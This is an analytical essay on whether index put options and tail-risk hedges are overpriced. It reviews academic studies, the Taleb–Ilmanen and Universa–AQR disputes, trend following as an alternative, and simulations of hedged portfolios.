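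Joshua Coval and Tyler Shumway's influential early study, *Expected Option Returns* (2001), used data that ended in 1995 to examine returns on straddles. A straddle combines a put with a call (a right to buy at a set price) at the same strike, so its owner gains from a large move in either direction. Straddles struck at the current index level, adjusted to remove their exposure to the market's direction, lost about 3 per cent of their value a week.

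Oleg Bondarenko's "Why Are Put Options So Expensive?" covered puts on S&P 500 futures from August 1987 to December 2000, which includes the crash of October 1987. According to CXO Advisory's *Is 40% Per Month Shorting Index Puts a Fair Return?*, sellers of at-the-money puts, whose strike equals the current price, earned an average of 39 per cent of the premium a month. Sellers of the puts furthest below the market earned 95 per cent. Bondarenko estimated that buyers lost $18 billion to sellers over the period. Buyers of at-the-money puts would have broken even only if crashes like that of 1987 had happened 1.3 times a year.

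Broadie, Chernov and Johannes (2006), in *Understanding Index Option Returns*, extended the record to June 2005, covering 215 months. Puts with a strike 6 per cent below the market lost 56.8 per cent a month on average. An investor who spent $1 on them every month would have paid $215 and got back about $93, roughly $20 of it from the last five months of 1987. Breaking even would have required about six more periods like that in under 18 years.

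Their figures also show that buying protection only when a boom looks dangerous can lose money even if prices later fall. During the technology boom, from January 1995 to September 2000, these puts lost 85.5 per cent a month. From October 2000 to February 2003, while share prices fell, they gained 67.2 per cent a month. An investor who began buying in January 1995 and kept buying throughout the fall would have lost about 40 per cent of the money spent.

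These percentages make protection sound more expensive than it is, because they measure losses against the premium and not against the portfolio. Suppose a one-month put 6 per cent below the market costs 0.4 per cent of the index, which corresponds to an implied volatility of about 20 per cent. An investor who lost 57 per cent of that premium every month would lose about 2.7 per cent of the insured portfolio a year, which is still a heavy cost. Sellers' returns look similarly inflated. A reader of CXO Advisory pointed out that a seller needs a large cash reserve to survive a crash, and estimated that Bondarenko's 39 per cent a month shrinks to about 6 per cent with the smallest sensible reserve and to 2 or 3 per cent with a safer one.

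### How much a fairly priced put should lose

A put can lose money on average without being overpriced. Shares tend to rise over time because investors want a reward for the risk of holding them. A put gains when shares fall, so its owner loses that reward on average, magnified by the put's leverage. Broadie and colleagues calculated the size of this effect using the Black–Scholes model, the standard option formula, which assumes that returns follow a bell curve with constant volatility. If shares return 6 per cent a year more than cash and volatility is 15 per cent, a correctly priced put with a strike price 6 per cent below the market loses an average of 22.5 per cent a month, or 39 per cent if volatility is 10 per cent.

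The three economists then simulated 25,000 histories of the same length as the real one, set to match the actual return and volatility of the index, and counted how often a fairly priced put did as badly as the real puts had. They repeated this with a second model, in which volatility rises and falls.

| Strike | Actual return a month | Expected, constant volatility | Chance of doing this badly | Expected, changing volatility | Chance of doing this badly |
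|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% below market | −56.8% | −20.6% | 8% | −25.8% | 24% |
| 4% below | −52.3% | −17.6% | 2% | −21.5% | 9% |
| 2% below | −44.7% | −14.6% | 0.4% | −17.5% | 3% |
| At market | −29.9% | −12.0% | 2% | −13.7% | 7% |

The puts with strike prices furthest below the market had the largest losses, but the evidence that they were overpriced is the weakest. They pay off so rarely that their average return over 18 years can vary widely by chance. In the constant-volatility simulations, the put was fairly priced in every history, yet its average return ranged from −65 to +28 per cent a month in nine out of ten.

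The evidence about straddles is much firmer, because their returns depend less on which way the market goes. Straddles lost more than either model could explain. Implied volatility averaged 17 per cent over the period and actual volatility only 15, so buyers paid for more movement than they got. Broadie and colleagues could explain the losses if sellers charged extra for the risk of sudden jumps or for uncertainty about the true volatility. In *Index Option Returns*, Chambers, Foy and colleagues (2014) could generally reject the view that put returns agree with standard models. They concluded that the cost of buying out-of-the-money puts may include a significant premium.

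A harder problem is that option prices may allow for crashes that did not happen in the years studied. Economists call this a peso problem because currency traders in the 1970s priced in a devaluation of the Mexican peso for years before it happened. Buyers of protection against a disaster that does not happen will always seem to have overpaid. Bondarenko devised a test meant to work even if crashes were missing from the data, and puts still looked too expensive. *Put Options Are Not Too Expensive* replies that his test allows for missing final prices but not for missing paths the index might have taken before the options expired.

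### Why sellers can charge extra

The gap between implied and actual volatility is called the variance risk premium. Cboe, the Chicago exchange that lists S&P 500 options, reported in *White Paper Shows Volatility Risk Premium Facilitated Higher Risk-Adjusted Returns* that implied volatility averaged 19.3 per cent from 1990 to 2018, while actual volatility averaged 15.1 per cent.

Taleb has objected that comparing averages in this way is misleading, because an option buyer's gains depend on the square of volatility. Suppose a buyer pays for 10 per cent volatility in two successive periods and gets 4 per cent, then 15. The buyer gains even though volatility averaged only 9.5 per cent, because the squares average 120.5, more than the 100 the buyer paid for. Comparing average volatilities therefore overstates the sellers' advantage, and the size of the error depends on how volatile the worst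 months were.

One explanation for the premium is that sellers want compensation for the risk of disaster. Thomas Rietz argued in 1988 that a small chance of economic catastrophe could explain why shares return so much more than safe debt. Robert Barro revived the argument in 2006 with a list of twentieth-century economic collapses. He put the chance of a disaster at about 1.7 per cent a year, with output per person falling by between 15 and 64 per cent. On their account, the same fear should raise the price of puts.

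Tim Bollerslev and Viktor Todorov tried to measure this fear in *Tails, Fears and Risk Premia* (2011). They applied extreme value theory to price moves within the day to estimate how often large jumps occur, and used short-dated options with strikes far from the market price to estimate how often investors paid as if they occurred. The compensation for large jumps varied a great deal over time. LeCompte, in *Fear of Disasters?*, reports that it accounted for more than half of the variance risk premium and about five percentage points of the yearly return on shares from 1990 to 2008. The estimate is as uncertain as any other figure for remote events, because extrapolating from ordinary jumps to disasters depends on the tail exponent. *Pricing of Volatility and Jump Risks in the Cross-Section* attributes low option returns mainly to the risk that volatility will rise, and to a lesser extent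 to jumps.

Other economists look at the people who trade options. Some investors feel a loss more keenly when the outcome is worse than they expected. *Asymmetries and the Market for Put Options*, by Farago, Khapko and Ornthanalai, shows that a market with enough of these investors has steady demand for puts and high put prices. The sellers have often been dealers, who hedge by trading the index but cannot hedge against a sudden jump, so they charge for taking on more of that risk than they want.

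Crash protection can be most expensive when it looks most necessary. Constantinides and Lian (2015), in *The Supply and Demand of S&P 500 Put Options*, argue that when the risk of disaster rises, customers want more puts just as dealers find it harder to get the credit they need to sell them. Prices rise most for out-of-the-money puts. Investors who wait for clear signs of danger before hedging may therefore pay more.

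The extra charge for crash protection should last if buyers are paying to insure against disasters that hurt nearly everybody, since few people want to take the other side. If the charge comes from a shortage of sellers, it should shrink once more sellers arrive.

### Puts made from shares

Ian Dew-Becker of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and Stefano Giglio of Yale separated the two in *The Decline of the Variance Risk Premium* (2025) by comparing real puts with synthetic ones, which a trader creates by buying and selling the market itself. The trader bets against the index, increases the bet each day as the index falls toward and past the strike, and reduces it if prices recover. The profits in a falling market resemble a put's. The trader pays no premium but loses money when prices swing back and forth, because the method requires selling after falls and buying back after rises.

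Dew-Becker and Giglio could calculate the returns on synthetic puts from share prices alone, so their series starts in 1926, six decades before their record of traded options. The synthetic returns had a correlation of more than 90 per cent with those of real puts, and they were strongly positive in the five most extreme market falls of the period. For most of that time, hardly anybody could have carried out the strategy cheaply. Firms offered a version of it as "portfolio insurance" in the 1980s, and in October 1987 many could not sell fast enough. The two economists use synthetic puts to estimate what protection is worth to people who trade shares, and compare that with what buyers paid for real puts in the options market.

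Both kinds of put should lose money in a rising market, so Dew-Becker and Giglio removed the part of each return that the market's moves explain. The remaining return on synthetic puts was close to zero over the whole century and never significantly negative over any ten-year period. Real puts did much worse until about 2010. They measured performance with an information ratio, the yearly return left after that adjustment divided by its volatility. For one-month puts with a strike price 5 per cent below the market, the ratio was −0.6 before May 2012 and 0.09 afterwards. The earlier ratio is about as far below zero as the reward for risk on shares has been above it.

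An investor who wants less risk can buy a put or own fewer shares. Before 2010, owning fewer shares was much better on average. Since then, on these figures, a put has cost about the same as an equivalent cut in shares. The put still loses money on average because it gives up part of the market's return.

Dew-Becker and Giglio think the extra charge disappeared because there were more sellers. Dealers were heavy net sellers of options until the financial crisis, and afterwards their net position moved to zero or slightly positive. Trading costs fell, and so did the mismatch between the index and the futures that dealers use to hedge. Jump risk showed no clear trend, and the market's tendency towards large falls rather than large rises grew stronger, so a decline in danger doesn't seem to explain why protection became cheaper. Dew-Becker and Giglio also built a model in which some investors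 can buy options but not sell them, and removing that restriction produces the same change.

Their data end in December 2022, and the sample after 2012 includes the crash of March 2020, when put buyers made large gains. The gap between real and synthetic puts had already stopped being statistically significant by January 2020, so the crash does not fully explain the loss of significance. But a gap may still exist, because returns this noisy make it hard to detect.

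A raw premium still appears in newer figures. Early Retirement Now (2026), a blog whose author sells options, reports that actual volatility in 2025 was three percentage points below implied volatility, despite the spike in April, and that the average gap since 2000 was about the same. This is consistent with Dew-Becker and Giglio, who also find a remaining premium but think it is now no larger than the reward for ordinary market risk. Because the gap is measured in volatility rather than variance, it gives little weight to the few turbulent months in which buyers make their money. It is weak evidence that puts were overpriced in 2025, and no evidence that the premium again exceeds the reward for market risk.

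### The new sellers

Since 2020 ordinary investors have put a great deal of money into funds that sell options. InvestmentNews' *Advisors expect premium income ETFs to stay hot in 2026* (2025) cites Morningstar figures showing that exchange-traded funds that earn income this way held less than $1 billion at the end of 2020 and $127 billion in 2025. ETFdb (2026) reports that a wider group, which includes funds that limit both gains and losses, took in more than $50 billion in the first half of 2026 and passed $300 billion in total.

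More sellers should make options cheaper. Dew-Becker and Giglio cite research by Laurent Calvet and colleagues showing that option prices fell when households gained access to investment products with built-in options. But the new funds cannot have caused the fall in the premium before 2020, because they hardly existed then. The growth of hedge funds is a more likely explanation for those years, since other research found that their returns resembled those from selling puts.

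The effect of these funds on the price of crash protection is harder to predict than their size suggests. Many of them own shares and sell calls at or above the current price. That lowers implied volatility near the market, and with it the price of puts at the same strikes, but not necessarily the price of puts 20 or 30 per cent below the market. Funds that protect investors against the first 10 or 15 per cent of a fall typically buy a put near the market and sell one further down, which may make distant puts cheaper compared with near ones. Nobody in these sources has measured the size of this effect. The three-point gap in 2025 gives no sign that the new money had reduced the premium by then.

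Selling puts did not bring easy profits from February 2006 to December 2015. Cboe's index of a strategy that sells at-the-money S&P 500 puts every month, with enough Treasury bills in reserve to cover any loss, returned 6.6 per cent a year before trading costs, according to LeCompte. The S&P 500 returned 7.1 per cent a year with dividends. The strategy carried less market risk, so it was not necessarily a poor one.

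### Ilmanen and Taleb on selling small probabilities

In *Do Financial Markets Reward Buying or Selling Insurance and Lottery Tickets?* (2012), Antti Ilmanen argued that investors overpay both for insurance and for assets that resemble lottery tickets, because they dislike catastrophes and love windfalls. He surveyed research on many markets and concluded that selling either had earned money over the long run, while buying either had done badly.

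In a 2013 comment in the *Financial Analysts Journal*, Taleb replied that no study had convincingly shown that small probabilities are overpriced in finance. He first objected that Ilmanen's option data left out the 1987 crash. He calculated that a put 12 standard deviations from the market returns 5,000 times its daily loss of value if a move that large happens, and a put 20 standard deviations away returns 230,000 times. At 250 trading days a year, the buyer of the first put breaks even if the move happens once in 20 years, and the buyer of the second if it happens once in about 900. A few decades without such a move are therefore almost no evidence about whether selling the second put is safe.

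He also argued that a put can gain value without the market ever reaching its strike. By his figures, if implied volatility quadruples, the price of a put with a strike 10 standard deviations below the market rises 143-fold, and he counted at least six such jumps in the previous 25 years. Studies that measure returns only at expiry miss these gains. This is a good objection to the method, but he overstates its practical value, because the gain goes only to investors who already own the put when volatility jumps and sell before it settles down.

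Taleb's other major complaint was about bank loans, which he counts as a way of selling tail risk. The International Monetary Fund put the losses of 2008 at more than $5 trillion, which he thought would cancel all the gains anyone had ever made from selling it.

In his reply, Ilmanen denied that he had advised anyone to sell insurance. He had found that selling it earns money on average but loses money at the worst times, and he thought the timing of those losses was the real attraction of Taleb's strategy of buying it. He would have liked to include 1987, but the indices he used began later, and academic studies that did include it still found very poor returns for buyers of out-of-the-money puts. He accepted that averaging volatilities is less accurate than averaging their squares. On the other hand, he worried that a quarter of a century containing both 1987 and 2008 may have had more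 than its share of crashes, which would make buyers' returns look better than they usually are.

Taleb and Ilmanen agreed on more than their tone suggests. Taleb wrote that options near the current price are "patently expensive" and that he used to sell them. They disagreed about options far from the current price. Ilmanen asked Taleb whether there was any price at which out-of-the-money options would be a bad deal. He added that if sellers were undercharging for such enormous payouts, buyers should worry whether the sellers could pay.

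Ilmanen is more convincing on the puts that researchers have studied, since those lost money for buyers even with the 1987 crash included. But Broadie and colleagues only studied puts with strikes up to 6 per cent below the market, because prices beyond that were too patchy, and Dew-Becker and Giglio stopped at 10 per cent. Taleb is right that these results do not establish how a put 30 per cent below the market is priced.

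### Pricing the far tail with a power law

Six years later, Taleb came close to answering Ilmanen's question. In *Tail Option Pricing Under Power Laws* (2019), he and four colleagues, including Brandon Yarckin and Mark Spitznagel, proposed a way to judge the price of a put with a strike far below the market from the price of one with a nearer strike. All five worked with Universa.

Ignoring interest, the fair price of a put is its average payout. If falls follow a power law, the chance of a fall larger than d (as a fraction of the index) is (l/d)^α, where l reflects how volatile the market is. Adding up this chance over every fall beyond the strike gives a price proportional to

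l^α × d^(1 − α) / (α − 1)

For two puts on the same index with the same expiry, l cancels out, and the ratio of their prices depends only on the distances and the tail exponent:

P(d₂) / P(d₁) = (d₂ / d₁)^(1 − α)

An analyst doesn't need to estimate volatility because the nearer put's price already reflects it. The full version for puts also corrects for the fact that shares cannot fall by more than 100 per cent, which makes each price proportional to d^(1 − α) − α + (α − 1)d.

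The table applies this full version to the earlier example, in which the index is at 5,000 and a two-month put with a strike of 4,000 costs 5 points. The last column uses α = 2.75, the value Taleb and his co-authors chose. The bell-curve column uses an implied volatility of 28 per cent for every strike.

| Strike | Bell curve | Power law, α = 4 | Power law, α = 2.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
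| 3,500 | 0.12 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 3,000 | 0.0004 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

An analyst who extended the bell curve from the nearer put would think that the 3,500 put, at 1 point, cost eight times its fair value. Under a power law with α = 2.75, the same price would be half of fair value. Taleb and colleagues' main argument against the academic literature is that many findings of "overpricing" come from applying thin-tailed models to price ranges where they fail.

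They then looked at S&P 500 puts at the end of 2018. Market prices did follow a power law, but with a higher α than the estimated 2.75, so distant puts were cheaper relative to nearer ones than that estimate would justify. If fear of disaster were inflating the price of the most distant puts in particular, they should have been relatively more expensive.

Taleb and his co-authors acknowledge that the method cannot show that any put is cheap in absolute terms. Suppose the market uses α = 4, the true α is 2.75, and the 4,000 put costs 5 points but is worth only 2.5. The 3,500 put is worth about 1.05 points and sells for 1.4, so it is a better buy than the 4,000 put but still overpriced. The 3,000 put is worth almost exactly its price.

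The argument also depends heavily on the choice of α. An α of 2.75 fits daily falls in the S&P 500, but the tail seems to be thinner over longer periods. If α for two-month falls is nearer 4, the market's prices in the example are about right. The example also uses a single day's settlement prices, taken after a steep fall in December 2018, which may not represent calmer years.

### Thirty years of premiums

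As the earlier 17-year example showed, buyers learn little from their own results about whether a put is fairly priced. Suppose an investor buys a two-month put every two months for 30 years, 180 in all, and any put that pays off returns 100 times its price. If one put in 120 pays off, the buyer loses 17 per cent of the money spent on average. If one in 80 does, the buyer gains 25 per cent. Even a 30-year record helps less than might be expected in telling these two cases apart.

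Thirty years of results do little to distinguish the bad bargain from the good one. If purchases are independent, the chance of at most one payoff in that time is 56 per cent for the bad bargain and 34 per cent for the good one. Someone who thought the two equally likely before seeing such a record would raise the probability of the bad one only to about 62 per cent.

The buyer's own profit is just as misleading. A buyer who gets two payoffs finishes 11 per cent ahead, and 44 per cent of buyers get at least two even when the put is overpriced. A buyer who gets only one finishes 44 per cent behind, and roughly a third of buyers do that badly or worse even when the put is underpriced. Telling an overpriced put from an underpriced one with at most a one-in-twenty chance of error either way would take roughly 6,400 purchases, or more than 1,000 years.

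Adding other countries' markets helps less than it seems to, because markets tend to crash together. The change around 2010 in puts that pay out much more often also shows that odds and prices would not stay the same for 1,000 years.

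## Simulations of a crash hedge inside a whole portfolio

Most of the option studies above measure a put's returns on their own. Someone who buys a tail hedge also owns the shares it protects, and Taleb argues that only the combined result matters. In *Four Points Beginner Risk Managers Should Learn from Jeff Holman's Mistakes* (2014), he wrote that anyone calculating the cost of insurance should count the returns on investments that the buyer would not have made without it. Simulations of whole portfolios can test this argument, but those published by AQR, Universa and others reach different results, mostly because they use different puts and compare them with different alternatives.

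### How a hedge with no profit can raise growth

The earlier example of a 30 per cent gain and a 20 per cent loss showed that a hedge with no profit of its own can raise compound growth, because large losses reduce growth disproportionately. A standard approximation gives the size of the effect:

growth ≈ average return − variance / 2

Final wealth per dollar invested is the product of the yearly factors 1 + r, where r is the year's return, so its logarithm is the sum of the terms ln(1 + r). When r is small, each term is close to r − r²/2, so the average term is roughly the average return minus half the variance.

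Suppose shares gain 12 per cent in nine years out of ten and lose 40 per cent in the other. Their average return is 6.8 per cent a year, but they compound at only 5.2 per cent. (The approximation gives 5.6 per cent because it understates the damage from a loss as large as 40 per cent.) A hedged investor spends 2 per cent of her portfolio on puts at the start of each year and invests the rest in shares. The puts expire worthless in the good years and pay ten times their cost in the crash. Over the ten years she spends 2 per cent of the portfolio ten times and gets 20 per cent back once, so the puts make no profit.

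| Portfolio | Good year | Crash year | Compound growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares only | +12.0% | −40.0% | 5.2% |
| 2% in puts that pay 10 times | +9.8% | −21.2% | 6.2% |
| 2% in puts that pay 5 times | +9.8% | −31.2% | 4.8% |
| 80% shares, 20% cash at 3% | +10.2% | −31.4% | 5.1% |

The hedge adds a percentage point a year if the puts pay ten times their cost. If they pay five times, it does worse than no hedge and worse than the mix with 20 per cent in cash, which loses almost the same amount in the crash. The break-even multiple is about 6.6. At that multiple, a put that pays off once in ten years loses a third of the buyer's money on average, but the investor ends up no worse off than without the hedge. The one-month puts in Broadie and colleagues' record lost more, 57 per cent, which in this example would correspond to a multiple of only 4.3.

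Much of the benefit depends on what the investor does with the payout. Suppose the crash comes in the first year. An investor who started with $100 then has $58.80 in shares and $20 from the puts. The $20 buys as many shares as $33 would have before the crash. If she spends it on shares, she finishes the decade with $182, compared with $166 for an investor who never hedged. If she leaves it in cash at 3 per cent, she finishes with $162, less than the unhedged investor, even though the puts paid out as intended.

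The other crucial assumption is how often the crash comes.

| Crash comes once in | Shares only | 2% in puts that pay 10 times | Multiple needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 2.4% | 4.7% | 4.5 |
| 10 years | 5.2% | 6.2% | 6.6 |
| 15 years | 7.4% | 7.4% | 10.4 |
| 20 years | 8.6% | 8.0% | 14.6 |

If a crash of this size comes once in 15 years, the unhedged investor is ahead by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Whether the hedge is worth buying depends on whether such a crash comes every ten years or every 15, and nobody knows which.

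### Universa's case for a small stake in puts

Universa advises its clients to put about 3.3 per cent of their money into its hedge and the rest into risky assets. On this argument, a client with crash protection can hold shares instead of the common 60/40 mix of shares and bonds, and the extra return on the shares pays for the hedge. In *An AQR warning and a 3,612 % return*, Potter, Peterseil and Galouchko describe a letter from Mark Spitznagel to investors. It includes a table showing that a portfolio of 96.7 per cent S&P 500 and 3.3 per cent Universa had no loss in March 2020. By Universa's calculation, the portfolio had also earned 11.5 per cent a year since March 2008, against 7.9 per cent for the index.

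The arithmetic of compounding is too weak to explain Universa's success, although Dubach credits it in *Long Volatility Premium*. Berger, Nielsen and Villalon (2011), in *Chasing Your Own Tail (Risk)*, put the average volatility of American shares since 1970 at 16 per cent a year. Half the variance is then about 1.3 percentage points, which is the most a hedge could add by smoothing returns if it made no profit itself. Universa reported a margin of 3.6 points, so its puts must also have made a large profit, by a rough calculation about 80 per cent a year on the sum invested. The case for Universa therefore depends on whether its puts were cheap, or whether the period contained more crashes than their prices allowed for.

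In July 2020, the economist Michael Edesess published a check in Advisor Perspectives of whether Universa's figures were plausible. He did not know which options the firm bought, so he used Cboe prices from January 2006 to May 2020 and assumed that an investor spent 3.33 per cent of the portfolio on the first day of each year on a put with about two years to run and a strike price about 60 per cent below the market. The table shows yearly returns in the first three rows and total returns in the last two.

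| Period | Shares with the hedge | 60/40 | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2008 to March 2020 | 11.0% | 6.7% | 7.9% |
| January 2006 to May 2020 | 9.4% | 7.0% | 8.2% |
| January 2006 to December 2019 | 8.9% | 7.4% | 9.1% |
| November 2007 to February 2009 | −31.8% | −33.3% | −52.2% |
| February to March 2020 | +13.5% | −12.3% | −20.9% |

These results support Universa's comparison with 60/40. The hedged portfolio earned more than 60/40, lost slightly less in the financial crisis, and did worse only in a small dip in 2010. Its lead over the S&P 500 for the whole period came entirely from the spring of 2020. If Edesess had ended the simulation in December 2019, the hedge would have reduced returns by 0.2 points a year, a reasonable price for cutting the worst loss from 52 to 32 per cent.

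The test's weak point is its choice of put. Edesess chose it partly because one bought in January 2020 would have gained about as much as Universa reported, so the test was bound to show the hedge doing well in 2020. He also warned that such puts rarely trade and that more buyers would push up the price.

### Trend following as the rival

AQR thinks most investors who want protection should use trend following instead. A trend follower buys what has been rising and sells short what has been falling, usually with futures contracts on shares, bonds, currencies and commodities. If a market keeps falling, the trend follower sells it short and makes money from the rest of the fall. Trend followers pay no premium, but they lose money when prices reverse sharply, much like the owner of the synthetic puts described earlier.

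The drawback is delay, which Noguer i Alonso and Al-Fallouji (2026), in *Tail Risk Management with Puts and Trend Following*, express in a formula. Their trend signal is a running total of past returns in which older returns gradually lose weight, and the trader switches from buying to short-selling when the total drops below zero. If the signal stands at M, fades at a rate γ and meets a market that falls steadily at a rate c, the switch comes after a time

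t = (1/γ) × ln(1 + γM/c)

Suppose shares have been rising at 12 per cent a year and then lose 40 per cent over the following year. If the trader's signal halves the weight of returns after 12 months, the trader switches after about three and a half months, when shares are down 14 per cent and have another 30 per cent to fall. But if shares drop by 10 per cent in a single day, the trader still owns them that evening, because only a one-day fall of about 15 per cent would turn the signal. A faster signal, which halves the weight of returns after three months, turns after a one-day fall of only 4 per cent but also reacts to many ordinary dips.

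AQR's preference goes back to a 2011 paper in which Berger and colleagues simulated an S&P 500 portfolio from 1996 to 2010 with puts struck 7.5 per cent below the market. They replaced each three-month put a month before it expired and ignored trading costs. The puts helped between July 2007 and March 2009, but over the 15 years the protected portfolio finished well behind the index. They recommended other defences, including trend following and a portfolio that spreads risk equally among shares, government bonds and commodities. In the financial crisis the equal-risk portfolio lost 0.9 per cent, while a 60/40 portfolio lost 26.0 per cent. Much of its resilience depends on bonds rising when shares fall, but in 2022 both fell.

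*Tail Risk Hedging* (2020), by Antti Ilmanen, Thomas Maloney and Adrienne Ross of AQR, compared puts with trend following across several types of asset. In a passage quoted in The Irrelevant Investor's *How to Protect Your Portfolio* (2020), they reported that out-of-the-money puts had lost money in every decade of the roughly 35 years with good data, despite the crashes of 1987, 2008 and 2020. Trend following had made money over the long run. They accepted that puts protect more reliably in a sudden crash, but preferred trend following overall.

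The fullest comparison, AQR's *Should Your Portfolio Protection Work Fast or Slow?* (2022), covers the five largest falls in a global 60/40 portfolio since 2000. Tail-hedging funds did best in the two-month fall of 2020, while trend following was roughly flat. Trend following did best in the 25-month decline that began in 2000. Its lead was larger when AQR measured from the peak to the full recovery, because put buyers pay higher premiums after a crash and lose them as the market recovers.

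In the first nine months of 2022, an index of trend-following funds gained 35.6 per cent. Shares lost almost a quarter of their value, and regularly buying one-month puts 5 per cent below the market added 3.9 per cent to their return. These figures overstate the gap, because the 35.6 per cent is a return on all the money in a trend-following fund, whereas the 3.9 per cent came from insuring shares that the investor kept. Moving a fifth of a portfolio into the trend-following funds would have added about seven points, plus any losses avoided by owning fewer shares, which is still more than the puts added.

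Five episodes are a small sample, and AQR published them near the end of what was on course to be trend following's best year on record. A newer study covering about two centuries gives broader support. According to AdvisorAnalyst's *Which Defensive Investment Strategies Actually Work?* (2026), trend following made money on average in the worst tenth of months for a 60/40 portfolio, and in more than half of those months. Alpha Architect reports that, in the same study, puts protected investors in sharp falls but were expensive in the long run, and gold, a popular refuge, did badly in the worst months. Exchange-traded index puts only go back to the 1980s, so any conclusion about puts must rely on a much shorter record or on estimated prices.

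### The quarrel of 2020

Universa's very large gain in March 2020 set off a public dispute about crash hedges. On 23 April, AQR published *Portfolio Protection?*, which warned that the hedges with the largest gains in a crash probably lose most or all of their capital in good times, perhaps many times over. AQR had compared several strategies with a 60/40 portfolio in bad periods lasting from a week to ten years. Potter and colleagues report that puts did best by a wide margin in the short periods but fell behind when the bad period lasted longer than about three years.

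Taleb accused AQR on Twitter of issuing flawed reports and insulted Ilmanen, and Cliff Asness replied with insults. Bloomberg's *Black Swan Author Spars With Quant Legend Over Tail Risk Hedges* (2020) noted that Asness did not object to crash insurance as such, and that his firm ran a tail-risk product that had done very well that year.

Taleb told Potter and colleagues through a spokesperson that comparing the two firms' approaches was like comparing boxed wine with Bordeaux. His objection had some merit because the two sides were testing different things.

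| | Hedge | Compared with | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQR, April 2020 | Out-of-the-money S&P 500 puts | 60/40, trend following and other strategies | Bad periods of a week to ten years |
| AQR, July 2020 | One-month puts 5% below the market, with checks down to 20% below | Trend following | About 35 years |
| Universa | 3.3% in its own fund, the rest in the S&P 500 | S&P 500 alone | 2008 to 2020 |
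| Edesess | 3.33% in two-year puts 60% below the market, the rest in the S&P 500 | 60/40 and S&P 500 | 2006 to 2020 |

AQR did not test a share portfolio with a small stake in far out-of-the-money puts, which is what Universa sells. Edesess objected that even a put struck 20 per cent below the market is hardly tail insurance, since a yearly fall of that size is only about one and a half standard deviations. He also could not tell from the July paper what the rest of the portfolio contained.

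AQR was right to complain about the headlines, though, because Universa's 3,612 per cent return for March was on the small sum in the hedge. Aaron Brown, a former risk manager, compared it in a Bloomberg article to a homeowner who pays $100 a month to insure a $250,000 house. If the house burns down, the policy "returns" 249,900 per cent that month, but the homeowner has lost the house and paid premiums for years.

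AQR used a poor example to illustrate its claim that slow losses do more harm than fast ones. In its April paper, a portfolio that earns 6 per cent a year loses 20 per cent, either in one month or over a whole year. The fast loss leaves the portfolio down 15.6 per cent after a year, but only because it has 11 more months to grow. Edesess ridiculed the example, with some justification. The better argument for AQR's position is that long declines like those after 2000 and 2007 can outlast an investor's patience and her budget for premiums.

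Edesess's test does not support his conclusion that Taleb was right and Asness wrong, because he never simulated the puts that AQR had criticised. AQR's evidence that puts near the market are poor long-term investments still stands, and very distant puts may have been good value. Taleb and Ilmanen's argument in 2013 had reached much the same point.

### Puts and trend following together

Because trend following reacts with a delay, an investor might use both hedges, with puts to cover the first shock and trend following to cover a long decline. Noguer i Alonso and Al-Fallouji tested the combination on 2,000 simulated years of daily prices with changing volatility and sudden jumps. The puts are one-month contracts with strikes 10 per cent below the market, and the trend signal combines three speeds. The mixed portfolio holds half of each strategy. The last column shows the average loss in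 the worst 5 per cent of years, converted from their logarithmic scale.

| Strategy | Average return | Loss in the worst 5% of years |
|---|---|---|
| Shares only | −6.7% | 51% |
| Shares with puts | −5.7% | 47% |
| Trend following | +0.5% | 38% |
| Half of each hedge | −2.9% | 24% |

The mix had by far the smallest losses, and in the best proportions found for several scenarios, the put strategy's share was between 45 and 65 per cent. The mix helps because the hedges fail at different times. Trend following did much better than the puts in a scenario with frequent crashes, where it cut the worst losses from 76 to 36 per cent and the puts only cut them to 68. The trend signal doesn't turn in time for a single crash, but after several in one year it has already turned against shares.

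However, shares lose 6.7 per cent in the average simulated year. The model gives them a 7 per cent return before jumps, then adds three jumps a year of about −5 per cent each, which lower the return by roughly 14 points. Investors would have no reason to own shares in such a market. Cash, which earns nothing in the model, would beat the mix on both measures. A strategy that can bet against shares also looks better there than it would in a market that usually rises. The researchers present the simulations as illustrations of a mechanism and say that the best proportions depend on their assumptions. They also priced the puts from recent volatility with a standard formula, which leaves out the extra that real sellers have often charged. The case for combining the hedges is plausible, but these proportions don't show how much of either a real investor should hold.

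### Strike and maturity

A put with a strike closer to the market price pays off more often and costs more. In figures from MSCI's *Did hedging tail risk pay off?*, moving the strike changed return and protection but hardly affected the trade-off between them. The Sharpe ratio in the last column is the return above cash divided by volatility.

| Shares with puts | Average return | Largest drawdown | Sharpe ratio |
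|---|---|---|---|
| 10% below the market | 5.4% | 43.4% | 0.34 |
| 15% below | 5.8% | 45.1% | 0.33 |
| 20% below | 6.3% | 46.7% | 0.34 |

A collar did a little better. In a collar, the investor covers part of the price of the put by selling a call, which gives up gains above a set level. With the put 20 per cent below the market, the collar returned 6.9 per cent with a largest drawdown of 44.1 per cent.

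All these portfolios still lost more than 40 per cent at their worst, even though they held puts only 10 per cent below the market. One reason is that the strike of each new put is set from the current, lower price. Newfound Research (2020) gives the example of an investor who buys puts 10 per cent below the market every quarter. If the index falls 9 per cent in each of four quarters, it ends the year 31 per cent lower, but none of the puts pays out and the investor also loses four premiums.

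Even when the puts pay off, an investor who happens to renew them just before a fall gets much more protection than one who renews in the middle of it. Newfound reduces the role of luck by dividing the puts into batches that expire in different months.

Longer maturities help with slow declines but do not remove the cost. A second test by Newfound Research (2020) used nine-month puts, replaced monthly, whose prices moved by about a quarter as much as the index. Covering an S&P 500 portfolio with them cost 2.3 per cent a year before fees, even counting the gains of 2008 and 2020. Edesess's two-year puts, with strikes so far below the market that hardly any fall would reach them, had a much better record. It isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the design and how much from his choosing the put with hindsight.

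### The size of the hedge

Even at a good price, a larger hedge helps only up to a point. The results below are for the example with a crash every ten years.

| Share of portfolio spent on puts each year | Puts pay 10 times | Puts pay 5 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 1% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 6.2% | 4.8% |
| 4% | 6.5% | 4.1% |
| 8% | 5.9% | 2.2% |

If the puts pay ten times their cost in a crash, growth is highest when the investor spends about 4.3 per cent a year on them, enough to come through the crash without a loss. Spending more than that is a bet on a crash. If the puts pay only five times their cost, she does best with no hedge. An investor who is unsure which payoff to expect has good reason to keep the hedge small, since spending 8 per cent on overpriced puts lowers growth by three points a year, while spending 1 per cent lowers it by about a fifth of a point.

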